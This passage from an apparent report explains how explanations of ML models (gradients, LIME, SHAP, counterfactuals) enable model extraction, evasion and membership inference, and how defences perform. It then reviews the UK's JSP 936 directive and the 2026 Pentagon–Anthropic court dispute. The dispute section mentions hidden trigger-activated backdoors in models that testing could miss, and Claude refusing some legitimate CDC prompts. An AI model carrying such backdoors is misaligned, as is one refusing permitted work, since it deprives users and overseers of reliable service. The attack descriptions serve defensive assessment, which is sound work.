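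The proof requires exact gradients and linearly independent units, so the network cannot have more units than inputs. It also covers only one hidden layer. Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question, though their experiments included some. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday's *SoK* (September 2026), a survey of 25 attack studies, reports that a copy of a network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For two larger image networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold, but the target accuracy was lower.

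### Why counterfactuals help too

A counterfactual explanation shows an attacker where the decision changes, even though it contains no weights. In the logistic example, the decision is yes when the model's score is above 0.5, which happens when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is positive. The decision boundary is the line where this sum is zero, and the point on that line closest to (1, 1) is (0.4, 1.3).

If the service returns that point, the attacker can draw the whole boundary. The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, so the change from (1, 1) to (0.4, 1.3), which is -0.6 in one input and +0.3 in the other, shows that the weights are in the ratio 2 to -1. The line must also pass through (0.4, 1.3), so the attacker can now predict every yes or no from a single answer. With the score of 0.818, the attacker could also work out the scale of the weights and complete the copy of the model.

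Counterfactuals for real applicants are usually less informative because they tend to change as few inputs as possible and may overshoot the boundary. A letter with a counterfactual that changes only x₁ might give the point (0.25, 1), and the attacker would need a second such point to draw the boundary line. With d inputs, the attacker needs d suitable points.

In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy of a model on 1,000 queries and their counterfactuals. The data came from Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The attackers knew the distribution of each input but not how the inputs were related, and the copy still agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Offering several different counterfactuals per query made copying easier. This creates a conflict for a bank, because applicants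 would also prefer to have a choice, such as between borrowing less and waiting nine months. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, but they assumed that the service always returns the best counterfactual in its neighbourhood.

### How much copying costs in practice

How much explanations help an attacker copy a model depends heavily on the data. In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) trained copies to match both a model's predictions and its explanations. Their attacker knew the model's architecture and had some of its training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attacker needed 10,000 queries without explanations and 84% fewer with gradients. They took $0.25 as a typical price per query, so the attacker saved $2,100. On handwritten digits,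 LIME explanations cut the number of queries by about 90%. On a set of Covid images and a set of time series, most explanations barely helped, and a few made the copy worse.

Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used LIME or SHAP to choose its next query. It closely copied a logistic model for breast cancer after 100 queries, but the same approach failed on images, where the importance of a single pixel means little. They also describe an attack on a larger image network that cut the queries needed for a copy with 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which most services would still notice.

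Explanations helped attackers evade a model more than they helped them copy one. Quan and colleagues tried to alter photographs slightly so that an image classifier would give a wrong label of their choice. After 1,000 queries, they succeeded with 1.7% of the images when they saw only the label, and with 61% when they also saw the gradient. With the gradient, they knew which way to change each pixel, which they otherwise had to estimate by trial and error.

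### Working out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker starts with a complete record. For example, they might have a neighbour's financial details and want to know whether the neighbour once applied to the bank. They submit those details, receive a score with an explanation, and reduce the explanation to a single number.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) used the variance of the attribution, which they calculated by subtracting the average from each value, squaring the results and adding them up. For the logistic model at (1, 1), the gradient of (0.298, -0.149) has a variance of 0.100. At (3, 1), the score is 0.996, the gradient shrinks to about (0.008, -0.004), and the variance is only 0.00007. This point is much further from the decision boundary, so small changes to the inputs hardly affect the score.

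Training reduces errors on the training records, which tends to push the boundary away from them. Other records are more likely to lie near the boundary and have a large variance, so the attacker chooses a variance threshold and guesses that every record below it was in the training data. This works best when a model overfits, meaning that it does much better on its training records than on new ones.

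Most experiments give the attacker equal numbers of training records (members) and other records (non-members), so random guessing is right 50% of the time. Average accuracy can hide a serious leak, because an attack might identify a few people with near certainty and guess blindly about everyone else. So researchers also report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing at that setting would find 0.1% of members.

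### The attacks of 2021 and 2022

Shokri and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on six datasets. They used either the best possible threshold or one derived from "shadow" models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Gradients revealed membership in the training data for two datasets, Purchase (shopping histories with 600 features) and Texas (hospital stays with 6,170). The Texas model overfitted badly, classifying 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on Adult, where the model was 85% accurate on both training and new records, or on the records of diabetic patients. It also failed on two sets of photographs, because their gradients vary too much between pictures.

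LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, also revealed nothing to the attacker. Shokri and colleagues suggested that both methods were safe because they query the model on altered records unlike anything in the training data, which means they may also describe its behaviour on real records poorly.

Explanations that cite training examples revealed far more, because showing the past records that most influenced a decision discloses training data directly. For data with many features, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the whole dataset. Unusual records had more influence and appeared in explanations more often, which put members of minorities at greater risk. An ethical reviewer would want to know this before approving such a design.

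A year later, Quan and colleagues reversed the finding on LIME and SmoothGrad with a small change to the attack. The 2021 attack used explanations of the model's raw output for one class, which takes no account of the other classes. Quan and colleagues explained the final probability instead, and gave the attacker 200 known training records for tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on their five datasets, alongside the results of a simple attack that guesses "member" whenever the model predicts the correct label.

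| Data | 2021 attack | Gradient, new attack | LIME, new attack | Correct label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 56.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 55.7 |
| Texas | 64.2 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 | 55.9 |
| Covid images | 51.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 55.7 |
| Time series | 48.9 | 58.9 | not tested | 56.2 |

Attacks using SmoothGrad did about as well as those using the plain gradient. But on the Texas data, an attacker who knew the correct label could do slightly better without the explanations. A high success rate therefore does not prove that the explanation caused the leak. Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should run the same attack with and without the explanation and report the difference, which many have not done.

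### DeepLeak and XposedMIA

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, January 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of traffic signs. The attacker saw only the model's explanations, but knew its architecture and trained a shadow model on part of its training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images from SHAP values, 10% from LIME, and 45% from Anchors, a method that lists conditions sufficient for a decision. The 2021 attack identified between 0.1% and 0.3% on the same dataset.

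Access to the target's training data accounts for some of this. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the shadow model on separate data, detection from LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, while detection from SHAP stayed at about 5%. The source of the shadow model's non-members may matter more. In the first version, they came from the same source as the members, and the attack found no more than 0.52% of members with any of the seven methods tried. The high figures appeared after the researchers drew the non-members from a different source. Some of the attack's success may therefore come from telling two kinds of picture apart, which is easier than detecting membership.

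In *XposedMIA* (November 2026), Hamdache, Kara and colleagues used distance from the decision boundary instead of variance. For a counterfactual, the distance between the person's record and the altered one is a direct estimate. In the logistic example, (1, 1) and (0.4, 1.3) are 0.67 apart. For LIME, they calculated the record's distance from the boundary of the simple model that LIME fits around it. They left out SHAP because it provides no comparable distance.

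The attacker saw a label and an explanation, and needed one query per person. To set the threshold, the attacker also had records already known to be members or non-members. The main tests on tabular data used 270 to 300 of each, but 20 to 30 of each gave similar results. The targets were small neural networks. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the Purchase, Texas and Location datasets, the last of which has 446 features.

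| Information the attacker used | Queries per person | Purchase | Location | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the label was correct | 1 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| LIME | 1 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 64.0 |
| Counterfactual built from a similar record (NICE) | 1 | 84.8 | 74.0 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual by Wachter and colleagues' method | 1 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| Counterfactual from a widening search (Growing Spheres) | 1 | 95.0 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
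| Labels of many altered copies | 10,000 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 80.3 |

The last row comes from an earlier attack on other researchers' models, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that explanations mainly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, since an attacker who made many queries without explanations did better on Location than any of the single-query attacks. On Texas, LIME did worse than checking the label, and on Adult all three counterfactual methods were within a percentage point of guessing.

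Even a failed search for an explanation can leak information. On the Texas data, the widening search found a counterfactual for 96% of non-members but only 78% of members, probably because members lie further from the decision boundary. A letter with the words "we could not find a change that would have altered the decision" would be weak evidence that the applicant's record was in the training data.

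### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to make explanations coarser. If the logistic service rounds everything to one decimal place, the attacker at (1, 1) receives a score of 0.8 and a gradient of (0.3, -0.1). Working backwards gives weights of about 1.9 and -0.6 and a bias of 0.1, which is a poor copy of the model. But an honest user would conclude that the first input matters three times as much as the second, when it actually matters only twice as much. Rounding to three decimal places avoids misleading users but still lets the attacker recover the weights to within 0.002. A bank could drop the numbers and list only the main reasons, but an attacker can still learn from the list which inputs to vary.

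Ben Hmida and colleagues tested coarser explanations. They capped extreme values, set small values to zero, and had SHAP and LIME divide images into fewer segments. With new settings, detection from SHAP on CIFAR-10 fell from 5% to zero. They report that, across all their methods and defences, leakage fell by 46.5% to 95% and explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

The 3.3% figure warrants some caution because it measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The researchers also tried a measure of faithfulness but dropped it because its values varied wildly between methods. An explanation method that gave every applicant the same three reasons would be perfectly stable. In the tests, adding noise even improved the stability score, by 88% for one gradient method on traffic signs. A bank that adopted these settings would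 have to repeat the deletion test to learn whether its explanations were still true.

An attacker who can repeat a query can also reduce the noise by averaging the answers. If the noise is independent, averaging 100 answers reduces the random error to a tenth. A service can prevent this by always returning the same noise for the same input, but then the attacker can change the input very slightly each time. In one extraction experiment described in the survey by Oksuz and colleagues, Yan and colleagues altered the explanations before release, which changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. For honest users, noise could mean that two applicants with identical forms receive different reasons, or that an attribution puts the wrong input first.

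In differential privacy, the developer adds measured noise during training, which mathematically guarantees that including or leaving out any one person's record can change the resulting model only to a limited extent. This guarantee extends to explanations calculated from the model alone, but Oksuz and colleagues point out that some explanation methods also use a set of reference records, which needs its own protection. Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the model, or protect the details of a new applicant.

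Its practical results were uneven. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained models this way, with fairly weak guarantees, the models lost between 2.5% and 10% of their performance. Detection from SHAP on CIFAR-10 fell from 5% to zero, but detection from Anchors fell only from 45% to 42%. On traffic signs, LIME still exposed 18% of members, compared with 22% before. Oksuz and colleagues cite other experiments in which the added noise substantially damaged the explanations, and warn that the noise can move the decision boundary, making the change a counterfactual recommends harder to carry out. A separate technique applies differential privacy to the counterfactuals themselves. It removed most of the advantage they gave someone copying the model and kept some of their value to applicants.

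Query limits leave each explanation intact, but they slow outside bias testers as well as attackers. Explanations also make the limits less effective. At 100 queries a day, copying the CIFAR-10 model takes 16 days with gradients and 100 days without them. A limit cannot stop an attack that needs only one answer, such as the logistic example or the test of a single neighbour in *XposedMIA*.

Switching explanations off does not remove the risk completely, because an attacker who sees scores can generate explanations with LIME, although this would take 5,000 queries per record at the standard setting in *XposedMIA*. Oksuz and colleagues describe successful attacks that used explanations generated this way. Protecting one output is also of little use if another is left exposed. Liu and colleagues attacked a service that disguised its confidence scores but published its attributions as usual,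 and the attributions were enough for a strong membership attack.

### From the laboratory to a deployed system

The laboratory attackers had unusually good access, since they could submit thousands of invented records and receive immediate, precise answers. Someone attacking the bank through its refusal letters would have to file thousands of applications, each with a payslip, and wait for replies by post. The experiments more closely resemble an attack on a supplier that offers its fraud model over the internet and returns SHAP values with every score.

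The data differ too. The biggest leaks came from image data or from badly overfitted models with hundreds or thousands of inputs. A loan application has perhaps a few dozen inputs and is more like the Adult dataset, where the attacks failed. The closest case to the bank's in the survey is an attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. Using counterfactuals from one method, the attack found 5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, which is five times better than guessing. Several other combinations of data and method gave results close to random.

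Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members also makes an attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Suppose the bank's city has a million adults, 10,000 of whom are in the training data, and an attacker has everyone's details. An attack that correctly classifies 85% of each group flags 8,500 members and 148,500 other people, so only about 5% of its flags are correct. An attack that finds 5% of members, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, flags 500 members and 990 other people. About a third of this second attack's flags are correct, which makes it more dangerous to the people it finds. An assessor should therefore ask for results at low false alarm rates.

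These results don't prove that a deployed system is safe. Attacks improve, and the 2021 result for LIME was out of date about a year later. Averages can also hide the risk to people with unusual records, which tend to leak more than typical ones. The bank's team can answer much of the question by attacking its own model, first with the explanations in the exact form that applicants and officers receive, and then without them.

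### Explanations that only an assessor sees

Nearly all these attacks require the attacker to query the service and receive an explanation. If only the assessor can request explanations, an outsider cannot use them to copy the logistic model or test whether a neighbour's record was in the data. The bank can give the assessor exact SHAP values for thousands of applications, far more than it could safely print in letters. Coarsening these values or adding noise to them would only make the assessment worse.

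The main risk is then a leaked report. SHAP values can reveal the applicant's own answers, even if that person's record was never in the training data. Suppose a report on the logistic model lists SHAP values of 1.0 and -0.5 for one applicant, and the average of both inputs is 0.5. A thief who knows the weights, 2 and -1, can divide each SHAP value by its weight and add the average to recover the applicant's inputs, (1, 1). Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi proved exact recovery of this kind is possible for linear regression. Luo and colleagues achieved approximate recovery for more complicated models, in tests that included services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They first sent their own records to the service to learn how inputs and explanations correspond, then applied this to someone else's report.

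Deleting names from the report is therefore not enough. Duddu and Boutet, also in the survey, inferred race or sex from explanations even when the model used neither as an input, because other inputs were correlated with them. An assessor's report checking for discrimination could thus reveal the race or sex of the people it was meant to protect.

A report may also contain a simplified model, such as a short decision tree that imitates the original. Anyone who obtains the tree has a rough copy of the original and can study it with no query limit. Naretto and colleagues found that these simplified models can leak more than the originals about whose records were in the training data. The bank should test a simplified model for leakage before publishing it, because it cannot take the model back.

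Ordinary measures such as encryption, a short list of readers, an access log and a deletion date can protect a confidential report without reducing the quality of its explanations. The assessor can further limit the damage from a leak by keeping the attributions for individual applicants in a separate file and putting only totals in the main report. The bank can explain that address history drives the wrongful flags for recent arrivals without revealing any individual's SHAP values, so it can circulate that finding much more widely than the evidence behind it.

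## Military AI: the British rulebook and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces restrict most information by default, whereas a bank has to make an effort to limit its explanations to a few assessors. Armed forces therefore need ways for people to understand an AI system that few of them are allowed to examine. Britain's Ministry of Defence has published rules for this. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) has spent most of 2026 in court over whether Anthropic, a supplier that sets ethical limits on its AI model, is a security risk.

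### Security as part of ethics

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its AI rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936. The rules apply to AI projects across the ministry, from object recognition in surveillance footage to language models in personnel departments. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice that teams apply as far as they can.

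The ministry's five ethical principles require teams to assess a system's effects on people, name the humans responsible for it, make sure the relevant people understand it, reduce bias and harm, and show that it is reliable. Reliability includes security, so a security analysis is part of showing that a system is ethical. BSI's cloud catalogue takes nearly the opposite approach, covering bias only where it affects information security.

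Suppose the British Army buys a model that scans drone footage and draws a box around anything it takes for a military vehicle. An analyst looks at each box and decides whether to report it. (The tool and its figures are invented.)

### Testing in place of explanation

Under the principle of understanding, the team must list the groups that deal with the vehicle model and work out how much each needs to know. The ministry's examples include designers, operators, regulators, allied forces and civilians. Explanations should suit each group, and not everyone needs every detail.

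The ministry then concedes that engineers may understand well how a machine learning system works in general and still be unable to explain one of its decisions in human terms. It holds that effectiveness and performance are what matter, and relies on testing rather than explanation. Testers can measure how often the vehicle model is wrong without knowing why it drew a particular box, and a commander can judge from their results whether the risk is worth taking.

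For these tests, the directive requires developers to keep the pictures that train the model separate from those that verify it. The verification must cover the full range of conditions in which the army wants to use the tool, including realistic edge cases, and developers must show that the tool behaves safely outside that range. The tool must also meet its performance targets with a degree of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

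That last requirement can be hard to meet. Suppose the army wants to be 95% confident that the tool wrongly boxes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. The testers would need to run it on about 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles without a single mistake, because a tool with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

The calculation assumes that the test pictures resemble what the drone will see in service. Suppose a more modest test uses 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the model wrongly boxes 20 of them, or 2%. Analysts working without the tool make the same mistake 3% of the time. The tool therefore meets the target of "globally at least equivalent" performance that the ministry sometimes accepts, which means doing no worse overall than whatever the AI replaces. But 50 of the pictures show vehicles in snow, and 10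 of the 20 mistakes are among them. The error rate is 20% in snow and about 1% elsewhere. The overall rate hides this difference, just as the bank's average hid its treatment of recent arrivals.

An explanation such as a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that influenced the model most, could help here. It might show that the model reacts to deep tracks behind a vehicle. The testers would then suspect that mud and sand cause trouble too, before anyone had collected pictures of either. Heat maps can misrepresent what influenced the model, whereas a measured error rate does not depend on a theory of how the model works. The ministry still recommends that models come with explanations and measures of uncertainty that their users can understand.

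Testing is a much weaker substitute for explanations when an enemy chooses the pictures the model sees. A test on pictures of three thousand ordinary cars doesn't show how the model would handle a lorry painted with a pattern meant to fool it. The directive requires a separate analysis of misleading inputs, and the army should include that analysis in its case for using a model without explanations.

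Error rates do not explain individual mistakes either. If soldiers fire on a civilian car because of a wrong box, an investigator will want to know why that box was wrong. For that, the army must at least have kept the picture, the model's output and the analyst's decision.

### What security may hide

Paragraph 64 of the directive requires teams to take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when they decide what to show people. If they have well-founded reasons not to give full visibility, they should find another way for people to reach a sufficient understanding.

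The directive's wording slightly favours secrecy, because teams must consider the reasons for it, while finding an alternative is only good practice. A team that hid everything and offered no alternative would still breach the general principle that relevant people must appropriately understand the system, but teams can interpret "relevant" and "appropriately" broadly. The UK Ministry of Defence does not define a well-founded reason in the directive or list the alternatives.

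For the vehicle model, a security-cleared tester from outside the project could instead study the heat maps and report the conclusions. Analysts could train on a set of the model's past mistakes. A commander might need only a page listing the conditions in which the tool is unreliable.

Under paragraph 81, however, designers should make the attack surface as small as is reasonably practicable, and they must tell the person who owns the risk about every remaining vulnerability they know of. A heat map on every analyst's screen is an additional output, and an enemy who captured a terminal could learn from it that hiding the tracks matters more than hiding the vehicle. In experiments by Quan and colleagues, attackers likewise found an image model much easier to fool when they could see its gradients.

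However, removing the heat map also deprives the analyst who has to catch the mistakes in snow. A sensible compromise would be to give testers the exact heat maps and analysts a plain warning, such as "expect false boxes in snow". The warning is sensitive too, because an enemy could learn from it when the tool performs badly, but it reveals much less about how to fool the tool. The smaller attack surface and the alternative route to understanding are both recommendations, so the directive does not settle which takes priority. The ministry expects teams to balance its principles in almost every project.

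Classification and intellectual property also affect what the army can show. A model built with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and an explanation that displays training pictures would presumably need the same protection. Intellectual property is more negotiable, because the army can bargain over a supplier's secrecy before signing a contract. The ministry recommends that contracts cover access to data, algorithms and models, as well as people's need to understand the AI.

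### The ethical risk assessment

The team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project and repeat it whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. For the vehicle model, the first assessment would cover mistaken boxes around civilian cars, the analyst's ability to reject them, and who is responsible for a report based on one.

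The assessors rate each risk by combining its impact and likelihood, and the rating determines how senior the approver must be.

| Ethical risk rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant in the ministry, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

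AI for "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. Projects with high enough ethical risk must also go to the ministry's policy unit for AI and autonomy.

Under this arrangement, a project can be referred to a minister because of its ethical risk alone, even if it is so cheap that it would not normally get senior attention. This is an advantage over the test catalogues, in which the supplier or tester often decides how much scrutiny a system needs.

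However, the approval level depends on the residual risk, meaning the risk left if all the controls are in place and working as intended. Without controls, the vehicle model might rate as severe. The team then lists two controls, the analyst's check and a ban on use in snow, and the rating falls to moderate, so the Army can approve the project itself. If tired analysts accept nearly every box within two seconds, the first control does little real checking and the rating is wrong.

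An assessor could test this control by adding 40 known mistakes to a normal shift's work. If the analysts catch 36, the control works roughly as the rating assumes, but if they catch only 12, the project probably needs a more senior approver.

The security analysis runs alongside the ethical assessment. It has to start as early as practicable and cover the data used to develop the model as well as the finished product. The directive also recommends covering the supply chain and the development environment. The two processes affect each other. If the security team removes the heat map and the analysts then catch fewer mistakes, the ethical risk has risen, and the team should redo the ethical assessment even though the model is unchanged. Connecting the boxes to a weapon would be a much larger change, because the tool would then contribute directly to the use of force.

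The team must safely halt development or use if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, and may resume only when it can manage the risk sufficiently. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, it must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This rule applies if the army's drones start sending back snowy footage and the system draws more boxes around civilian cars.

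It may be hard to follow during a battle. The ministry accepts that ethical risks sometimes require trade-offs with military needs, provided the organisation's senior officer for responsible AI makes sure someone identifies and manages them. A commander who would lose sight of enemy tanks by switching the tool off has a serious reason to leave it on. The directive makes someone responsible for that choice but gives no rule for making it.

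### What is known of British practice

On publication, the UK Ministry of Defence described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised reports from the senior officers for responsible AI and described the work as at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had such an officer, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, while a minority were not yet using AI.

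The officers make sure that their organisations have the procedures and people to develop, test and certify systems, but do not do this work themselves. Local teams manage most of the risks. The Army's officer would therefore confirm that somebody had assessed the vehicle model, but would probably rely on others to judge the quality of the assessment. For projects with significant ethical risk, the directive recommends an ethics manager and an independent check, but requires neither.

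The ministry also has an ethics advisory panel, which met ten times between its creation in 2021 and the 2025 report. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and some are critics. The panel helped write the five principles and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. Its role is advisory, and officials and ministers still give the approvals in the table.

The ministry concluded from the officers' statements that the level of governance matched that of AI use. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the organisations were reporting on themselves. Each must back its annual statement with evidence that an auditor could check, but the statement goes to the ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary. The directive does not require the ministry to publish a system's rating, its test results or the reasons for withholding an explanation. The ministry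 also declines to list which systems comply, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does.

Outsiders can therefore read the procedure but cannot check whether the team behind a given system followed it. They cannot tell whether the controls behind a low rating work, or whether a secret system's operators gained a sufficient understanding of it in another way. In November 2024, even the framework for scoring ethical risk was preliminary guidance for internal use. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, but publishing the number of systems at each rating and the number of projects halted would give little help to an enemy.

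### How the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began

The British ministry also worries about depending on suppliers. It recommends that teams check whether another country's export controls could stop the ministry from modifying or operating an AI system. In the American dispute, the supplier imposed the restriction, partly for ethical reasons.

Anthropic develops the Claude language models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details this history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That July, it awarded Anthropic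 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI allows surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

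Amodei presented these limits as based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, much as an assessor might define the conditions in which a system is safe to use. But Anthropic also said that removing them would contradict its deeply held values. Better test results might have resolved the concern about reliability, but they could not have resolved this moral objection.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also threatened that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including civilian agencies that have their own AI rules. Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business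 with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no US company had publicly received this label before under these laws, which protect military systems from enemy sabotage or infiltration.

### Could Anthropic interfere with Claude?

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon, he argued, would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

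Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it. The delivered model does not change by itself, and the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The testers give the new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses.

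The government then put more weight on what Anthropic could do before delivery. It argued that because AI models are opaque, a new version might contain a change that is hard to detect. This concern is technically sound. Testers who gave a model 3,000 realistic prompts could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in response to one rare phrase, though they would very probably notice if the model refused 1% of the prompts.

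But the same is true of every supplier of such models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company. Rita Lin, the California judge, found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate, and the government did not claim that its audit of the existing software had found any wrongdoing.

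The British ministry and the Pentagon both test AI systems they cannot fully explain. The ministry treats a good test result as grounds for accepting a system. In this dispute, the Pentagon's lawyers argued that being unable to fully explain such systems justified excluding Anthropic, whose existing models had passed the tests.

### The case for the government

The government has a serious argument that does not depend on secret sabotage. A military system that refuses an instruction during an operation has failed, whatever the supplier's motives. Security assessors would call this a loss of availability. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argued that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital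 supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nothing in the record suggests that the company tried to stop it. The refusals show that training can make a model unsuitable for legitimate government work, but neither episode is good evidence that Anthropic intended to interfere.

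Michael defended the designation again on CNBC on 20 November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is the work that companies in the military supply chain do. The limits he described are much broader than the two the California court recorded at the end of the negotiations.

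The Pentagon could deal with a supplier's limits less drastically by testing a model for refusals and buying another if it found too many. Nobody disputed its right to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a changeover. The legal dispute was about whether the Pentagon could go further and label the company a security risk.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each designation had its own route to review. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court interference in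 military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes part of the difference between the rulings to the wording of the two laws. The rulings also differ on constitutional questions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the appeals court's reasons on those questions.

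| | California district court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
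| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin read the statute before her as aimed at covert acts. She reasoned that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms, or an adversary by being difficult to trust. She also doubted that the government believed its own warning. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had considered declaring it essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Since then, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer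 model. A temporary need for Claude could explain why the Pentagon kept using it despite distrusting the supplier, but it less easily explains new projects.

For the D.C. Circuit majority, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contractual limits through Claude's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might fail to act when needed. The majority counted training a model not to perform certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

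Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems, while the majority of the court in Washington said it could enforce its limits through training. Both statements can be true if the first is about a model already delivered and the second is about the next one. An assessor should distinguish remote interference from changes made in training, because they call for different defences. A customer can prevent remote interference by cutting off the supplier's access, but it has to rely on testing, its power to reject a new version and, to some extent, trust to protect itself against changes made in training.

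The majority's reading could affect much simpler products. Suppose the supplier of the vehicle model trains it to stop drawing boxes when someone connects it to an automatic gun, and says so clearly in the contract. Under JSP 936, the army could record this limit as an operating condition, and would need a new ethical assessment before connecting the model to such a gun. In the United States, the same training might now count as manipulation even though the supplier disclosed it.

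Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. In her view, Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, which is different from a US company openly building safety restrictions into its products. The ruling might also discourage suppliers from disclosing where a model is unreliable if they expect to be punished for it, and assessors depend on those disclosures.

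### Who saw the assessment

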